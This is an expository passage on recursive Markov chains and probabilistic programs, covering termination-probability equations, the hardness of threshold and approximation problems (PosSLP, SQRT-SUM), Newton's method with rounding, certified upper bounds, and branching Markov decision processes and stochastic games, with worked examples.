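Etessami and Yannakakis model such programs as recursive Markov chains, which have finitely many components, one for each procedure. Each component is a finite Markov chain with entries, where a call can begin, and exits, where it can return. A component may also contain boxes, which stand for calls to other components or to the same component. When the token enters a box, it jumps to an entry of the called component. If it later reaches an exit there, it continues from the box's return port for that exit.

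The state of the process consists of the token's position and the stack of boxes whose calls have not yet returned. The stack can grow without limit, so a finite description defines an infinite Markov chain.

Suppose a procedure F has two exits, "yes" and "no". It returns yes with probability 7/16 and no with probability 1/16. With the remaining probability 1/2, it calls itself twice, then returns yes if the two answers agree and no if they differ. F has one box for the first call and two for the second, one for each possible first answer, so the box on the stack during the second call records the first answer.

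For each position u and each exit e of the same component, let x(u,e) be the probability that a run starting at u with an empty stack ends at e. There are three kinds of equation:

- If u is itself an exit, x(u,e) is 1 when u = e and 0 otherwise.
- If the token moves from u to v with probability p(u,v), then x(u,e) = Σ p(u,v)·x(v,e).
- If u leads into a box b that calls a component at its entry s, then x(u,e) = Σ x(s,f)·x((b,f),e). The sum runs over the exits f of the called component, and (b,f) is the return port for f.

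The third equation sums over the exits f at which the call can return. Each term is the probability that the call returns at f times the probability that the rest of the run then ends at e.

Let y and z be the probabilities that F returns yes and no. After substitution, the equations are

y = 7/16 + (1/2)(y² + z²)
z = 1/16 + yz.

Adding the two equations gives s = 1/2 + (1/2)s², where s = y + z. The only solution is s = 1, so F returns with probability 1. Subtracting them gives d = 3/8 + (1/2)d², where d = y − z, so d is 1/2 or 3/2. Since d = 3/2 would make z negative, d must be 1/2, which gives y = 3/4 and z = 1/4.

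If every component has a single exit, the sum in the third equation has only one term and the system is a PPS. With k exits, the sum has k terms, each with coefficient 1. In the equations for F, the coefficients add up to 23/16 and 17/16, so P maps the point (1, 1) outside the unit square.

The earlier proof that a least fixed point exists does not apply here because it assumed that P maps the cube into itself. Etessami and Yannakakis instead use the fact that the true probabilities satisfy the equations. Because P is monotone, no iterate Pᵏ(0) exceeds these probabilities. Each iterate Pᵏ⁺¹(0) is also at least the probability of finishing within k steps. The iterates therefore converge to the true probabilities, which form the least fixed point q*.

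We can use the same equations to determine whether a program ever reaches a given position v, whatever is on the stack at the time. To do this, we add a new exit to every component and redirect v to the new exit of its own component. In every box, we connect the return port for the new exit to the new exit of the calling component. Reaching v then works like an exception, which ends all the pending calls one after another.

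### Probabilities extremely close to 0 and 1

The system

x₁ = 1/2, xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ²

from the previous section has the solution xₙ = 2^(−2ⁿ⁻¹), because each equation doubles the exponent.

A program for this system has one procedure per equation. The first tosses a fair coin and returns yes or no. Each later procedure calls the previous one twice and returns yes only if both answers are yes. If yᵢ is the probability that procedure i returns no, then

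yᵢ₊₁ = yᵢ + xᵢyᵢ,

because the first answer is no, or the first is yes and the second is no. The solution is yₙ = 1 − 2^(−2ⁿ⁻¹), so it takes exponentially many digits to distinguish yₙ from 1.

In a PPS, a value below 1 cannot be this close to 1, because the gap must be at least 2^(−4|P|). This bound does not apply to the equation for yᵢ₊₁, because its two coefficients add up to 2.

### Thresholds are hard even with one exit

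The SQRT-SUM reduction needs only one-exit procedures. For a number a between 0 and 1, the equation

x = (1/2)x² + (1/2)(1 − a)

has the solutions 1 − √a and 1 + √a, and the first is the least fixed point. It is the extinction probability of an individual that leaves two children with probability 1/2, no children with probability (1 − a)/2, and an immortal child with probability a/2.

To compare √d₁ + … + √dₙ with k, let m be the largest of the dᵢ and write one such equation for each i, with a = dᵢ/m². Its least solution is 1 − √dᵢ/m. A new first individual then picks one of these n types at random, so its extinction probability is the average,

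1 − (√d₁ + … + √dₙ)/(nm).

The sum of square roots is at most k exactly when this probability is at least 1 − k/(nm). To decide whether √2 + √3 ≤ 3, we set n = 2, m = 3 and k = 3, which gives a threshold of 1/2. The two extinction probabilities are about 0.529 and 0.423. Their average of 0.476 is below the threshold, so √2 + √3 is greater than 3.

The reduction from PosSLP turns a whole computation into a program. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the first step postpones every subtraction to the end. Represent each intermediate result g as a difference g⁺ − g⁻ of two non-negative numbers. Sums and differences are easy to write in this form, and so are products, because

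(g⁺ − g⁻)(h⁺ − h⁻) = (g⁺h⁺ + g⁻h⁻) − (g⁺h⁻ + g⁻h⁺).

The final result is then V − W, where two computations produce V and W using only additions and multiplications. The remaining task is to decide whether V > W. Etessami and Yannakakis add dummy operations so that both computations have the same number of levels, which alternate between addition and multiplication.

Each number g on level r gets a procedure that returns with probability αᵣ·g, where the scale αᵣ is the same for the whole level. For a sum, the procedure tosses a fair coin to choose which of the two terms' procedures to call. For a product, it calls the procedures for both factors with probability 2/7 and otherwise runs forever. If the factors' procedures return with probabilities p and p′, the product's procedure returns with probability (2/7)pp′.

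To compare V with W, we also need a probability that falls as W grows. Each number therefore gets a second procedure, which returns with probability 1/2 − αᵣ·g. For a sum, a coin toss works again. For a product, the construction uses the identity

1/2 − (2/7)pp′ = 3/7 + (2/7)·[(1/2 − p)·(1/2 + p′)/2 + (1/2 − p′)·(1/2 + p)/2].

For each factor on the right, a program can return with that probability. The second procedure for the first factor returns with probability 1/2 − p. To get (1/2 + p′)/2, a program returns at once with probability 1/4, calls the first procedure for the other factor with probability 1/2, and otherwise runs forever.

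Finally, the main program tosses a fair coin and calls either V's first procedure or W's second one. If α is the scale of the last level, it returns with probability

(1/2)(αV + 1/2 − αW) = 1/4 + (α/2)(V − W),

which exceeds 1/4 exactly when V > W.

For example, let V = (1 + 1)(1 + 1) = 4 and W = (1 + 1)(1 + 0) = 2. The inputs 1 and 0 correspond to probabilities 1/2 and 0, so the sums 2 and 1 correspond to 1/2 and 1/4. The products 4 and 2 then correspond to 1/14 and 1/28. The main program returns with probability (1/2)(1/14 + 1/2 − 1/28) = 1/4 + 1/56.

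No procedure in this construction calls itself, even indirectly. All the probabilities are therefore rational, and the comparison is hard only because their numerators and denominators can be exponentially long.

### With two exits, rough approximations are hard too

With two exits, a program no longer needs separate procedures for a number and its complement. Etessami and Yannakakis encode a number V as a procedure that returns yes with probability V/M and no with probability 1 − V/M. For a sum, the procedure tosses a coin to choose one of the terms, calls that term's procedure, and returns its answer. For a product, it calls the procedures for both factors and returns yes only if both answers are yes. The denominator M is the same for all numbers on a level, and it doubles at a level of additions and is squared at a level of multiplications.

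A comparison procedure A then tosses a fair coin to choose between the procedures for V and W. If V's procedure answers yes, or W's answers no, A calls itself twice. Otherwise, it returns. The probability of the two recursive calls is

c = 1/2 + (V − W)/(2M),

and the probability that A returns is the least solution of x = cx² + (1 − c). This is 1 if c ≤ 1/2 and (1 − c)/c if c > 1/2, so A returns with probability 1 exactly when V ≤ W. Deciding whether a termination probability is 1 is therefore at least as hard as PosSLP. With one exit everywhere, this problem takes only polynomial time.

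If V > W, the probability that A fails to return is at least 1/M, which may be far too small for an approximation to detect. Etessami and Yannakakis amplify this probability with another program, G. At the start of each round, G returns with a tiny probability b, obtained by repeated squaring. Otherwise, it calls A, and if A returns, the next round begins.

Let a be the probability that A never returns, and z the probability that G returns. Then

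z = b + (1 − b)(1 − a)z.

If a = 0, G can keep playing until it wins, so z = 1. If a ≥ 1/M, solving the equation gives

z = b/(a + b − ab) ≤ b/a ≤ bM.

For example, if M = 2¹⁶ and b = 2⁻³², then z is at most 2⁻¹⁶. A few more squarings make b small enough that bM is below any chosen ε. The probability that G returns is then either 1 or at most ε, depending on whether V ≤ W.

An algorithm that approximates termination probabilities within any constant error below 1/2 would therefore solve PosSLP. Stewart, Etessami and Yannakakis (2013) point out in *Upper bounds for Newton's method on monotone polynomial systems* that if such an algorithm ran in polynomial time, an ordinary computer could simulate, in polynomial time, a machine that performs each exact rational arithmetic operation in one step, however long the numbers are. They consider this highly unlikely.

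It is still easy to decide whether a termination probability is 0, because that depends only on whether any path leads to the exit. The table compares the two kinds of program.

| Question about a termination probability | One exit per procedure | Several exits |
|---|---|---|
| Is it 0? | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Is it 1? | polynomial time | at least as hard as PosSLP |
| Is it at least r? | as hard as PosSLP | at least as hard as PosSLP |
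| What is it, within a given error? | polynomial time | at least as hard as PosSLP |

### From PSPACE to the counting hierarchy

The reduction to the existential theory of the reals puts the threshold problem in PSPACE, and binary search then gives approximations of q*. Etessami and Yannakakis also used the theory to test whether a rational vector c equals q*, by checking that P(c) = c and that no non-negative solution is smaller than c in any coordinate.

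This takes time exponential only in the number of unknowns. Etessami and Yannakakis obtained a polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold problem on programs with a bounded number of procedures, each with a bounded number of entries and exits. The procedures can be of any length.

PSPACE remained the best general upper bound until 2026. That February, Andrews, Garg and Schost proved in *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy* (2026) that the counting hierarchy contains the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a complex solution. In June, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still listed the corresponding question for real numbers as open. The two AI-written proofs from that autumn answered it.

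*OpenAI Math Collection* lists OpenAI's proof as "Existential–universal real sentences in the counting hierarchy". According to Meiburg, the result covers sentences with any fixed number of alternations between "there exist real numbers" and "for all real numbers". His own manuscript places sentences with w blocks of these quantifiers in level 9w + 17 of the hierarchy, and a separate argument places sentences with a single existential block in the fourth level.

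Termination questions need only one block of quantifiers. A second block would allow questions about programs with adjustable probabilities. For example, one could ask whether some setting of the probabilities makes the program terminate with probability at least r, which means that every non-negative solution under that setting has x₁ ≥ r.

Meiburg's first proof begins by combining the equations into one polynomial F, a sum of squares that is never negative and is 0 exactly at the solutions. After a small perturbation, F's minimum is at one of the solutions of n equations whose leading terms are x₁⁵, …, xₙ⁵. These equations have at most 5ⁿ complex solutions. The numbers that describe these solutions are too long to write out, but algorithms in the counting hierarchy can compute any single bit. This proof does not aim for the lowest level of the hierarchy.

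The algorithm then checks whether one of these solutions is real and makes F close enough to 0. It computes a test value for each solution and multiplies these values together. Non-real solutions come in conjugate pairs, which do not affect the sign of the product. Each real solution with the right properties contributes a negative factor, so the product is negative exactly when the number of such solutions is odd. Since an even number would give the same sign as none, the algorithm also guesses a short list of derivative signs that picks out exactly one of them.

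These results make it unlikely that the threshold problem is PSPACE-hard, since that would place all of PSPACE in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. They do not provide a practical algorithm.

### Newton's method without a special role for 1

For a PPS, Newton's method becomes fast once the values equal to 1 have been replaced by constants. The procedure F shows why this does not work with several exits. The sum s of F's two exit probabilities satisfies s = 1/2 + (1/2)s², and Newton's method gains only one bit per step on this equation. The sum is 1, but the probabilities themselves are 3/4 and 1/4, so there is no value of 1 to replace.

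For systems that are not strongly connected, Esparza and colleagues left open how many steps Newton's method takes before it starts gaining bits of accuracy at a steady rate. Stewart and colleagues gave the first bound on the total number of steps. Their version of the method removes the unknowns whose value is zero, solves one group of mutually dependent unknowns at a time, and rounds the results down.

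Let d be the largest number of non-linear groups in any chain of dependencies. The running time is polynomial in |P|, 2ᵈ, the number of digits required, and the logarithms of the largest value and of the reciprocal of the smallest value. The last of these logarithms can be exponential, because the smallest value can be doubly exponentially small. For n unknowns, the time is polynomial in |P|, 2ⁿ and the number of digits.

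The slow family of equations from the previous section shows that this method cannot avoid an exponential dependence on d. Each group in that family turns an error of δ into an error of at least √δ, so getting ten correct bits after five such steps requires 320 correct bits at the start.

These bounds assume that a finite solution exists. This is always true for termination probabilities, but not for monotone polynomial systems in general. The equation x = x + 1, for instance, has no solution. Stewart and colleagues observe that deciding whether a finite solution exists is at least as hard as PosSLP. To see this, take a system with an unknown x₁ for which it is hard to tell whether its value is at least 1, and add the equation

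x₀ = x₀x₁ + 1.

If x₁ is below 1, the least solution has x₀ = 1/(1 − x₁). Otherwise, the iterates for x₀ grow without limit.

### Linear recursion and one-counter automata

Programs with several exits are easier to analyse if they are linearly recursive, meaning that a procedure makes no further calls once a call has returned. The second factor in each product is then a probability in an ordinary finite Markov chain, which we can compute first. Substituting these values leaves linear equations, so all the termination probabilities are rational, and Etessami and Yannakakis compute them exactly in polynomial time.

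A probabilistic one-counter automaton has finitely many control states and a counter that changes by at most 1 at each step. It is equivalent to a discrete-time quasi-birth-death process, a standard model in queueing theory, where the counter can represent the number of waiting customers. Let x(u,v) be the probability that an automaton starting in state u with the counter at 1 is in state v when the counter first reaches 0. Then

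x(u,v) = p₋(u,v) + Σ p₀(u,w)·x(w,v) + Σ p₊(u,w)·x(w,t)·x(t,v),

where p₋, p₀ and p₊ are the probabilities of steps that lower the counter, leave it unchanged and raise it. The first sum runs over all states w and the second over all w and t. In the last term, the counter has risen to 2, so it must first return to 1, in some state t, and then fall to 0. With a single state and probabilities 1/3 for down and 2/3 for up, this is the familiar equation x = 1/3 + (2/3)x².

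The states play the role of exits, so the equations can have several products with large coefficients. But a positive value cannot be doubly exponentially small. If there are k states and a path from 1 to 0 takes the counter above k², then the automaton has the same pair of states, one on the way up and one on the way down, at two different heights. Cutting out the parts between these heights gives a shorter path. The shortest path therefore has at most about k³ steps, and its probability has only polynomially many digits. A stack can force much longer paths, as in the program that squares 1/2 repeatedly.

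An earlier result had shown that Newton's method needs only polynomially many steps on these automata, but exact arithmetic can produce exponentially long fractions. Stewart and colleagues proved that Newton's method with rounding still converges fast enough to give a polynomial-time approximation algorithm. They extended the algorithm to model checking, where it approximates the probability that a run satisfies a fixed property, such as visiting a given state infinitely often.

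### Certified upper bounds

Newton's method approaches q* from below, so its iterates alone give only lower bounds. Tarski's test gives upper bounds, for general monotone systems too. If u ≥ 0 and P(u) ≤ u, then q* ≤ u. Anyone can check these two conditions without trusting the program that found u.

The previous section needed an error bound or a linear system to show that the extinction probabilities of X, Y and Z are all below 1. The vector u = (0.9915, 0.987, 0.9964) proves this directly, because P(u), about (0.99144, 0.98696, 0.99638), is smaller than u in every coordinate.

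For any PPS, every point on the line segment from q* to 1 is a certificate. Along this segment, each coordinate of P is a polynomial in the distance from q* with non-negative coefficients, so it is convex and lies on or below the straight line between its values at the two ends. Since P(q*) = q* and P(1) ≤ 1, it follows that P(x) ≤ x for every point x on the segment.

One can look for a certificate just above a Newton iterate x without knowing q*, by solving v = P'(x)v + 1, where 1 is the all-ones vector, and testing u = x + εv for a small number ε. The linear approximation of P around x has the value P(x) + εv − ε·1 at u, which is smaller than u if every coordinate of P(x) − x is below ε. The remaining terms are of order ε², so the test succeeds when ε is small and x is accurate enough for that ε. For x = 1/3 + (2/3)x², the third Newton iterate is 127/255, about 0.498. With ε = 0.001, u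 is about 0.501 and passes the test, so the solution lies between 0.498 and 0.502.

This method works whenever the spectral radius of P'(q*) is below 1. If it equals 1, there may be no certificate with rational entries. Suppose we change F so that it returns yes with probability 3/8 and no with probability 1/8, and still calls itself twice with probability 1/2. For any certificate u, adding the two inequalities in P(u) ≤ u gives

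1/2 + (1/2)s² ≤ s,

where s is now the sum of the two entries of u. This is equivalent to (s − 1)² ≤ 0, so s must be 1. Both inequalities must then be equalities, which makes u a solution of the equations. The only non-negative solution is y = 1 − √2/4 and z = √2/4, and both numbers are irrational.

In this example, lower bounds can replace a certificate. F cannot return both yes and no, so y is at most 1 − z, and any lower bound on z gives an upper bound on y. These upper bounds converge to y because F returns with probability 1. If a program has a positive probability of running forever, upper bounds found this way exceed the true value by at least that probability.

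## Branching processes with one decision-maker: Newton's method with max or min

A branching Markov decision process is a branching process in which a controller influences how individuals reproduce. Each type of individual has a set of actions, and each action has a set of rules. In every generation, the controller picks an action for each individual, which then reproduces by a randomly chosen rule for that action. The controller aims to either maximize or minimize the probability of extinction. *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis, 2012) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for approximating the optimal extinction probabilities. The algorithm is a version of Newton's method that solves a linear program at each step.

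### From actions to equations

The longer journal version, Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis (2020), has an example with two types of bacteria, which the controller wants to wipe out:

x₁ = max{0.3 + 0.7x₁², 0.4 + 0.5x₁² + 0.1x₁x₂, 0.5 + 0.2x₁² + 0.3x₁x₂}
x₂ = max{0.2 + 0.5x₁x₂ + 0.3x₂², 0.3 + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.5x₂²}.

Each polynomial corresponds to one action. Under the first action for type 1, a bacterium dies with probability 0.3 and otherwise splits into two of its own type. Under the other two actions, it is more likely to die, but one of its offspring may mutate into the more resilient type 2.

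The best extinction probabilities are about 0.700 for type 1 and 0.486 for type 2. The controller achieves them by using the last action listed for each type. If she always used the first action on type 1, no mutants would appear, but the extinction probability would be only 3/7, or about 0.43.

In general, the equations form a max-PPS if the controller wants extinction and a min-PPS if the controller wants to prevent it. The same equations describe recursive programs in which each procedure has one exit and a controller makes some of the choices. For these programs, the solutions are the highest or lowest probabilities of termination.

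### When one fixed action per type is enough

Let p(t) be the vector of best probabilities of extinction within t generations. Individuals reproduce independently, so the best probability for a group is the product of the best probabilities for its members. Hence p(t + 1) = P(p(t)). Since p(0) = 0, p(t) is the value iterate Pᵗ(0), and these iterates converge to the least fixed point q*.

Suppose the controller wants extinction. She can make its probability at least p(t) by playing for extinction within t generations, so she can get as close to q* as she likes. She cannot exceed q*, because under any strategy the probability of extinction within t generations is at most p(t).

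Suppose she wants to prevent extinction. Then every strategy gives an extinction probability of at least p(t) for every t, and therefore at least q*. She can achieve exactly q* by always using, for each type, an action whose polynomial is smallest at q*. Call this strategy σ, and let x = P_σ(x) be the equations with all other actions deleted. Then q* still solves these equations, and since the extinction probabilities under σ are the least solution, they are at most q*.

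This argument fails for max. Choosing an action whose polynomial is largest at q* still leaves q* as a solution, but the least solution may be smaller, as in the finite game where Max keeps moving from s to u and never tosses the coin. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that some choice of one fixed action for each type is still optimal for max, so the controller gains nothing by randomising, remembering the past, or treating two individuals of the same type differently.

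Programs with several exits are much harder to control. Etessami and Yannakakis showed that no algorithm can approximate the best termination probability within any non-trivial error. Even with one exit, some more general questions about a run's behaviour over time are undecidable.

### Where the best choice switches

Newton's method needs the derivative of P, but a max or min generally has a kink where two options tie. It is tempting to avoid this by keeping only the option that is best at the current point and taking an ordinary Newton step. The following equation, for a controller who wants to prevent extinction, shows what can go wrong:

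x = min{0.1 + 0.9x, 1/3 + (2/3)x²}.

The single-child action leaves no children with probability 0.1 and one child otherwise, so the line is certain to die out if the controller always uses that action. The two-child action gives an extinction probability of 1/2, which is the least fixed point.

At x = 0, the polynomials equal 0.1 and 1/3, so the single-child action looks better. The Newton step for x = 0.1 + 0.9x goes to 1. Both polynomials equal 1 there, so the method stays at 1, although the right answer is 1/2.

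Keeping only one option from each max can leave an equation such as x = x, for which the Newton step is undefined. For equations without products, this approach amounts to strategy iteration, which takes exponentially many rounds on some finite one-player games.

### Linearising the products and keeping the choice

The generalised Newton method keeps all the options. It first puts the system in the same normal form as for branching processes without a controller, except that an equation may also be the max or min of two unknowns. At the current point y, it replaces each product xⱼxₖ by its linear approximation

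yⱼxₖ + yₖxⱼ − yⱼyₖ

and leaves the other equations alone. Call the resulting system x = Pʸ(x). The next iterate, I(y), is the solution of a linear program:

- for a max-PPS, minimise the sum of the unknowns subject to Pʸ(x) ≤ x;
- for a min-PPS, maximise the sum of the unknowns subject to Pʸ(x) ≥ x.

These constraints are linear because max{xⱼ, xₖ} ≤ xᵢ means that xⱼ ≤ xᵢ and xₖ ≤ xᵢ, and min{xⱼ, xₖ} ≥ xᵢ means that xⱼ ≥ xᵢ and xₖ ≥ xᵢ. The reverse inequalities do not split this way, which is why the two linear programs use inequalities in opposite directions.

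In the one-type example, linearising the polynomial 1/3 + (2/3)x² at y = 0 gives the constant 1/3. The linear program therefore maximises x subject to x ≤ 0.1 + 0.9x and x ≤ 1/3, and its solution is 1/3. The first constraint comes from the single-child action and simplifies to x ≤ 1, so it does not affect the solution. The later iterates are also the Newton iterates for the two-child action.

The controller's best option can also change from one step to the next. Etessami and colleagues give an example that we can write with three types:

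x = 0.5 + 0.2y + 0.3z
y = 0.4x + 0.1z + 0.5xz
z = min{y, x²}.

The controller again wants to prevent extinction, and she can turn each Z into either one Y or two Xs. At the starting point (0, 0, 0), both products become 0, so z = min{y, 0} = 0. The other two equations are then x = 0.5 + 0.2y and y = 0.4x, which give x = 0.543 and y = 0.217.

At this new point, xz becomes 0.543z and x² becomes 1.087x − 0.295. Choosing one Y gives x = 0.734 and y = z = 0.467. The approximation of x² is then 0.502, which is higher, so one Y is now the better option. It remains so in all later steps:

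| Step | x | y | z | Option chosen for Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.543 | 0.217 | 0 | two Xs |
| 2 | 0.734 | 0.467 | 0.467 | one Y |
| 3 | 0.836 | 0.672 | 0.672 | one Y |
| 4 | 0.882 | 0.764 | 0.764 | one Y |
| 5 | 0.898 | 0.795 | 0.795 | one Y |
| 6 | 0.8999 | 0.7999 | 0.7999 | one Y |

The exact solution is (0.9, 0.8, 0.8). Etessami and colleagues write the system in normal form with five unknowns. They report that value iteration takes about 200 rounds to match the fifth Newton step and 400 to match the sixth.

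### Why it works for max

For equations without a controller, the proof of fast convergence used a halving property. Once the unknowns with value 0 or 1 are removed, one Newton step halves the error bound from λ(1 − q*) to (λ/2)(1 − q*). The new method needs the same property for I(y) whenever 0 ≤ y ≤ q*. For a fixed strategy σ, let N_σ(y) be the ordinary Newton step for x = P_σ(x).

In a max-PPS, I(y) lies between two known points, the upper of which is q*. A product exceeds its linear approximation by (xⱼ − yⱼ)(xₖ − yₖ), which is not negative at x = q*. Therefore Pʸ(q*) ≤ q*, so q* satisfies the constraints of the linear program. If two vectors satisfy the constraints, so does their coordinatewise minimum. The optimal solution I(y) is therefore the smallest vector that satisfies the constraints, so it is at most q*.

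The lower point is N_τ(y), where τ is an optimal strategy. Any vector that satisfies the constraints still does so when we delete the options that τ does not use. Every vector that satisfies this shorter list of constraints is at least N_τ(y), because the inverse matrix in the Newton step has no negative entries. So

N_τ(y) ≤ I(y) ≤ q*.

The new step gets at least as close to q* as a Newton step with an optimal strategy τ, even though the algorithm is not given τ. Since x = P_τ(x) has the same least solution q*, the halving property also holds for the new step.

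### Why it works for min

In a min-PPS, the new step may be worse than the Newton step with an optimal strategy. Every strategy σ gives extinction probabilities of at least q*, so y never exceeds them and N_σ(y) is well defined. Etessami and colleagues use this to show that I(y) is the lowest of the Newton steps N_σ(y).

The proof starts from any strategy σ and computes z = N_σ(y). If some min has an option with a lower value at z than the one σ uses, σ switches to it. The new Newton step is lower in at least one coordinate and higher in none, so the process never repeats a strategy and must end. It ends at a solution of x = Pʸ(x). This solution is at most N_σ(y) for every σ and also solves the linear program. The algorithm never runs this process, which might take very long. For max, the same process could reach a strategy with no well-defined Newton step.

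It follows that I(y) ≤ N_τ(y) ≤ q* for an optimal strategy τ, so the method never overshoots. But I(y) may be the Newton step of a strategy σ that is not optimal, and q* need not solve x = P_σ(x). The halving property therefore needs a new proof. Since P takes the minimum over all options, P_σ(q*) ≥ P(q*) = q*, and hence

P_σ'(q*)(1 − q*) ≤ P_σ(1) − P_σ(q*) ≤ 1 − q*.

So 1 − q* is still a cone vector, and the earlier calculation goes through with this inequality in place of an exact solution.

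### The polynomial bound

To compute the values of a system of |P| bits with error at most 2⁻ʲ, the algorithm first removes the variables whose value is 0 or 1. It then starts at 0 and takes j + 1 + 4|P| steps. After each step, it rounds every coordinate down to a multiple of 2 to the power −(j + 2 + 4|P|) and replaces negative numbers with 0.

The term 4|P| appears for the same reason as before. Fixing an optimal strategy leaves a PPS no larger than the original system, so every remaining value is at most 1 − 2^(−4|P|). With n unknowns, each linear program has at most 2n constraints, and its numbers have polynomially many digits. The whole computation therefore takes polynomial time.

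### Finding the values 0 and 1

As without a controller, the zeros are the unknowns that are still 0 after n rounds of value iteration.

To find the values equal to 1, Etessami and colleagues replace the spectral test with linear programming. Suppose first that the controller wants to prevent extinction, all the types depend on one another, no value is 0, and the coefficients of each polynomial add up to 1. The algorithm looks for weights between 0 and 1, not all 0, such that the children's expected total weight is at most their parent's weight, whichever action the controller uses. If such weights exist, the controller cannot make the population grow in the long run, so all the values are 1. Otherwise, all the values are below 1.

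For the types X, Y and Z, the weights would have to satisfy

v_X ≥ 0.2v_Y + 0.3v_Z
v_Y ≥ 0.9v_X + 0.6v_Z
v_Z ≥ v_Y and v_Z ≥ 2v_X.

Since v_Z ≥ v_Y, the first inequality gives v_X ≥ 0.5v_Y. The second then gives v_Y ≥ 0.45v_Y + 0.6v_Y = 1.05v_Y, so v_Y = 0 and all the weights are 0. The controller can therefore keep every extinction probability below 1.

If the types do not all depend on one another, the algorithm handles each group of mutually dependent types after the groups it depends on. A single option that leads to a value below 1 brings the whole group below 1, because the controller can steer towards it.

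A controller who wants extinction can avoid such options, so the test for max is more complicated. After some initial removals, the algorithm finds the largest weights between 0 and 1 such that, under every action, the expected total weight of a parent's children is at least the parent's weight. The survival probabilities 1 − q* satisfy this condition, because the probability that at least one child's line survives is at most the sum of the children's survival probabilities. The largest weights are therefore at least 1 − q*, so any type with weight 0 has extinction probability 1.

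A type can have a positive weight even when extinction is certain, as in the equation x = 1/2 + (1/2)x², which allows a weight of 1. So the algorithm also looks for a set of types in which the controller can keep all descendants within the set, hold their expected total weight exactly constant, and leave every type some chance of dying out. Extinction is certain for these types too. The algorithm then substitutes 1 for the value of each type it has found to be certain of extinction and repeats the search.

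This takes at most n linear programs, each with a number of unknowns proportional to n. The earlier test by Etessami and Yannakakis needed on the order of n³ unknowns, and a student who tried to implement it in 2013 found that the test was the bottleneck. In 2020, Etessami and colleagues noted that the new tests were not strongly polynomial, because they rely on linear programming, and that a strongly polynomial version would be a significant advance for finite one-player games.

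### From approximate values to a strategy

Finding an exactly optimal strategy is at least as hard as PosSLP. One can decide whether an extinction probability x₁ exceeds a number r by adding the equation x₀ = max{r, x₁} and finding an optimal strategy, which must choose x₁ if x₁ > r and r if x₁ < r. A strategy within ε of the optimum is easier to find, because it may choose either option when the two are close enough.

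How close an approximation must be depends on the system. At the solution of the example with X, Y and Z, turning a Z into one Y gives an extinction probability of 0.80, and turning it into two Xs gives 0.81. But the controller faces this choice repeatedly, and always choosing two Xs would raise the extinction probability of a single Z from 0.8 to about 0.94.

Etessami and colleagues bound how much small errors can grow in this way. To find a strategy within ε of the optimum for a min-PPS whose values lie strictly between 0 and 1, it is enough to compute a lower bound y on q* with an error of at most 2^(−14|P|−3)·ε and choose the option with the lowest value in y. The required number of digits is polynomial in |P| and log(1/ε).

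For max, choosing the option with the highest value in y can fail however accurate y is. One of their examples, written with four unknowns, is

a = max{b, d}
b = max{a, c}
c = max{b, ad}
d = 1/4 + (1/4)c + (1/2)ad.

All four values are 1/2. Suppose tiny errors make b look better than d and c look better than a. The controller then chooses b for a, c for b, and b for c. This leaves b = c and c = b, so a, b and c all have value 0 under this strategy.

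The algorithm repairs such a strategy by finding an unknown that has value 0 under the strategy but has another option that has a positive value and is almost as good according to y. It switches the unknown to that option and repeats. Here it first switches a to d, which raises both to about 0.29. The unknowns b and c still have value 0. The product ad is now positive, but its true value is 1/4, far below 1/2, so the algorithm does not choose it for c. Instead it switches b to a, and all four values become 1/2. Every switch gives at least one more unknown a positive value, so there are at most n switches.

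The strategy must also cover the unknowns removed at the start. For max, if an unknown has value 1, a bad choice among options that all have value 1 can reduce the result to 0. The 2020 algorithm uses the test for value 1 to find suitable choices, which don't require randomisation.

### What remains hard about exact thresholds

Deciding whether the best extinction probability is at least r is at least as hard as SQRT-SUM and PosSLP, since a system without decisions is a special case. A controller who wants extinction can achieve at least r exactly when one of the finitely many strategies that fix an action for each type does. One can guess this strategy and use a PosSLP subroutine to compare its extinction probability with r. For a controller who wants to prevent extinction, the same method checks whether she can bring the probability below r.

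This improves on the upper bound from the existential theory of the reals, which puts the problem in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy, because Meiburg proved a stronger upper bound for PosSLP. *Convexity is overrated* (2026), a paper on shortest paths across the surfaces of polytopes, uses his result to place in the second level a problem that can be solved by guessing and a PosSLP subroutine. The same reasoning puts the threshold problem for branching Markov decision processes in the second level.

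Comparing the optimal value with a threshold is easy if the controller instead optimises the expected total cost before extinction, where each action has a positive cost. Expected costs add up, so the equations contain a max or min but no products. As *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Branching Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes, linear programming then finds the optimal cost in polynomial time.

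## Two players and extinction: equations with both max and min

If an opponent controls some of the types in a branching process, the equations contain both max and min. The linear program used for each Newton step then no longer works, because max and min need inequalities in opposite directions. Each player can still play optimally by making one fixed choice per type, but nobody has published a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the values.

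### One system for programs and populations

A one-exit recursive simple stochastic game is a recursive Markov chain in which every procedure has a single exit and two players, Max and Min, control some of the positions. Max wants the program to terminate, that is, to reach the exit of the starting procedure with no calls pending. Min wants to prevent this.

Let x_u be the value of starting at position u with an empty stack. The equations are those of a finite game with the exits as targets, except at calls. If the program at u calls a procedure with entry s and continues at r after the return, then x_u = x_s·x_r.

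Etessami and Yannakakis give an example with one procedure, f. It returns at once with probability 1/4 and calls itself twice before returning with probability 1/2. With the remaining probability 1/4, Max chooses one of four moves:

- call f once more and then return;
- toss a fair coin to decide between returning and calling f once more;
- let Min decide between returning and calling f once more;
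- loop forever.

If s is the probability that f returns, these moves are worth s, (1 + s)/2, min{s, 1} and 0, so

s = 1/4 + (1/2)s² + (1/4)·max{s, (1 + s)/2, min{s, 1}, 0}.

The coin is the best move for every s below 1. Substituting it gives 4s² − 7s + 3 = 0, with solutions 3/4 and 1, so the value is 3/4.

A branching simple stochastic game is a branching process in which Max chooses the action for some types and Min for others. Max wants the population to die out. A program becomes such a game when each of its positions is treated as a type. An exit leaves no children. A call leaves two children, one for the entry of the called procedure and one for the position where the program continues. Every other position leaves one child, the next position of the token. In the other direction, each type becomes a procedure that picks a rule and then calls the children's procedures one after another.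 Both translations take polynomial time, and both games give the same max-min-PPS.

The players have different information in the two games because a program finishes the first child's whole line of descent before it starts on the second, while all the individuals in a population reproduce at once. The games have the same values because neither kind of information helps the players.

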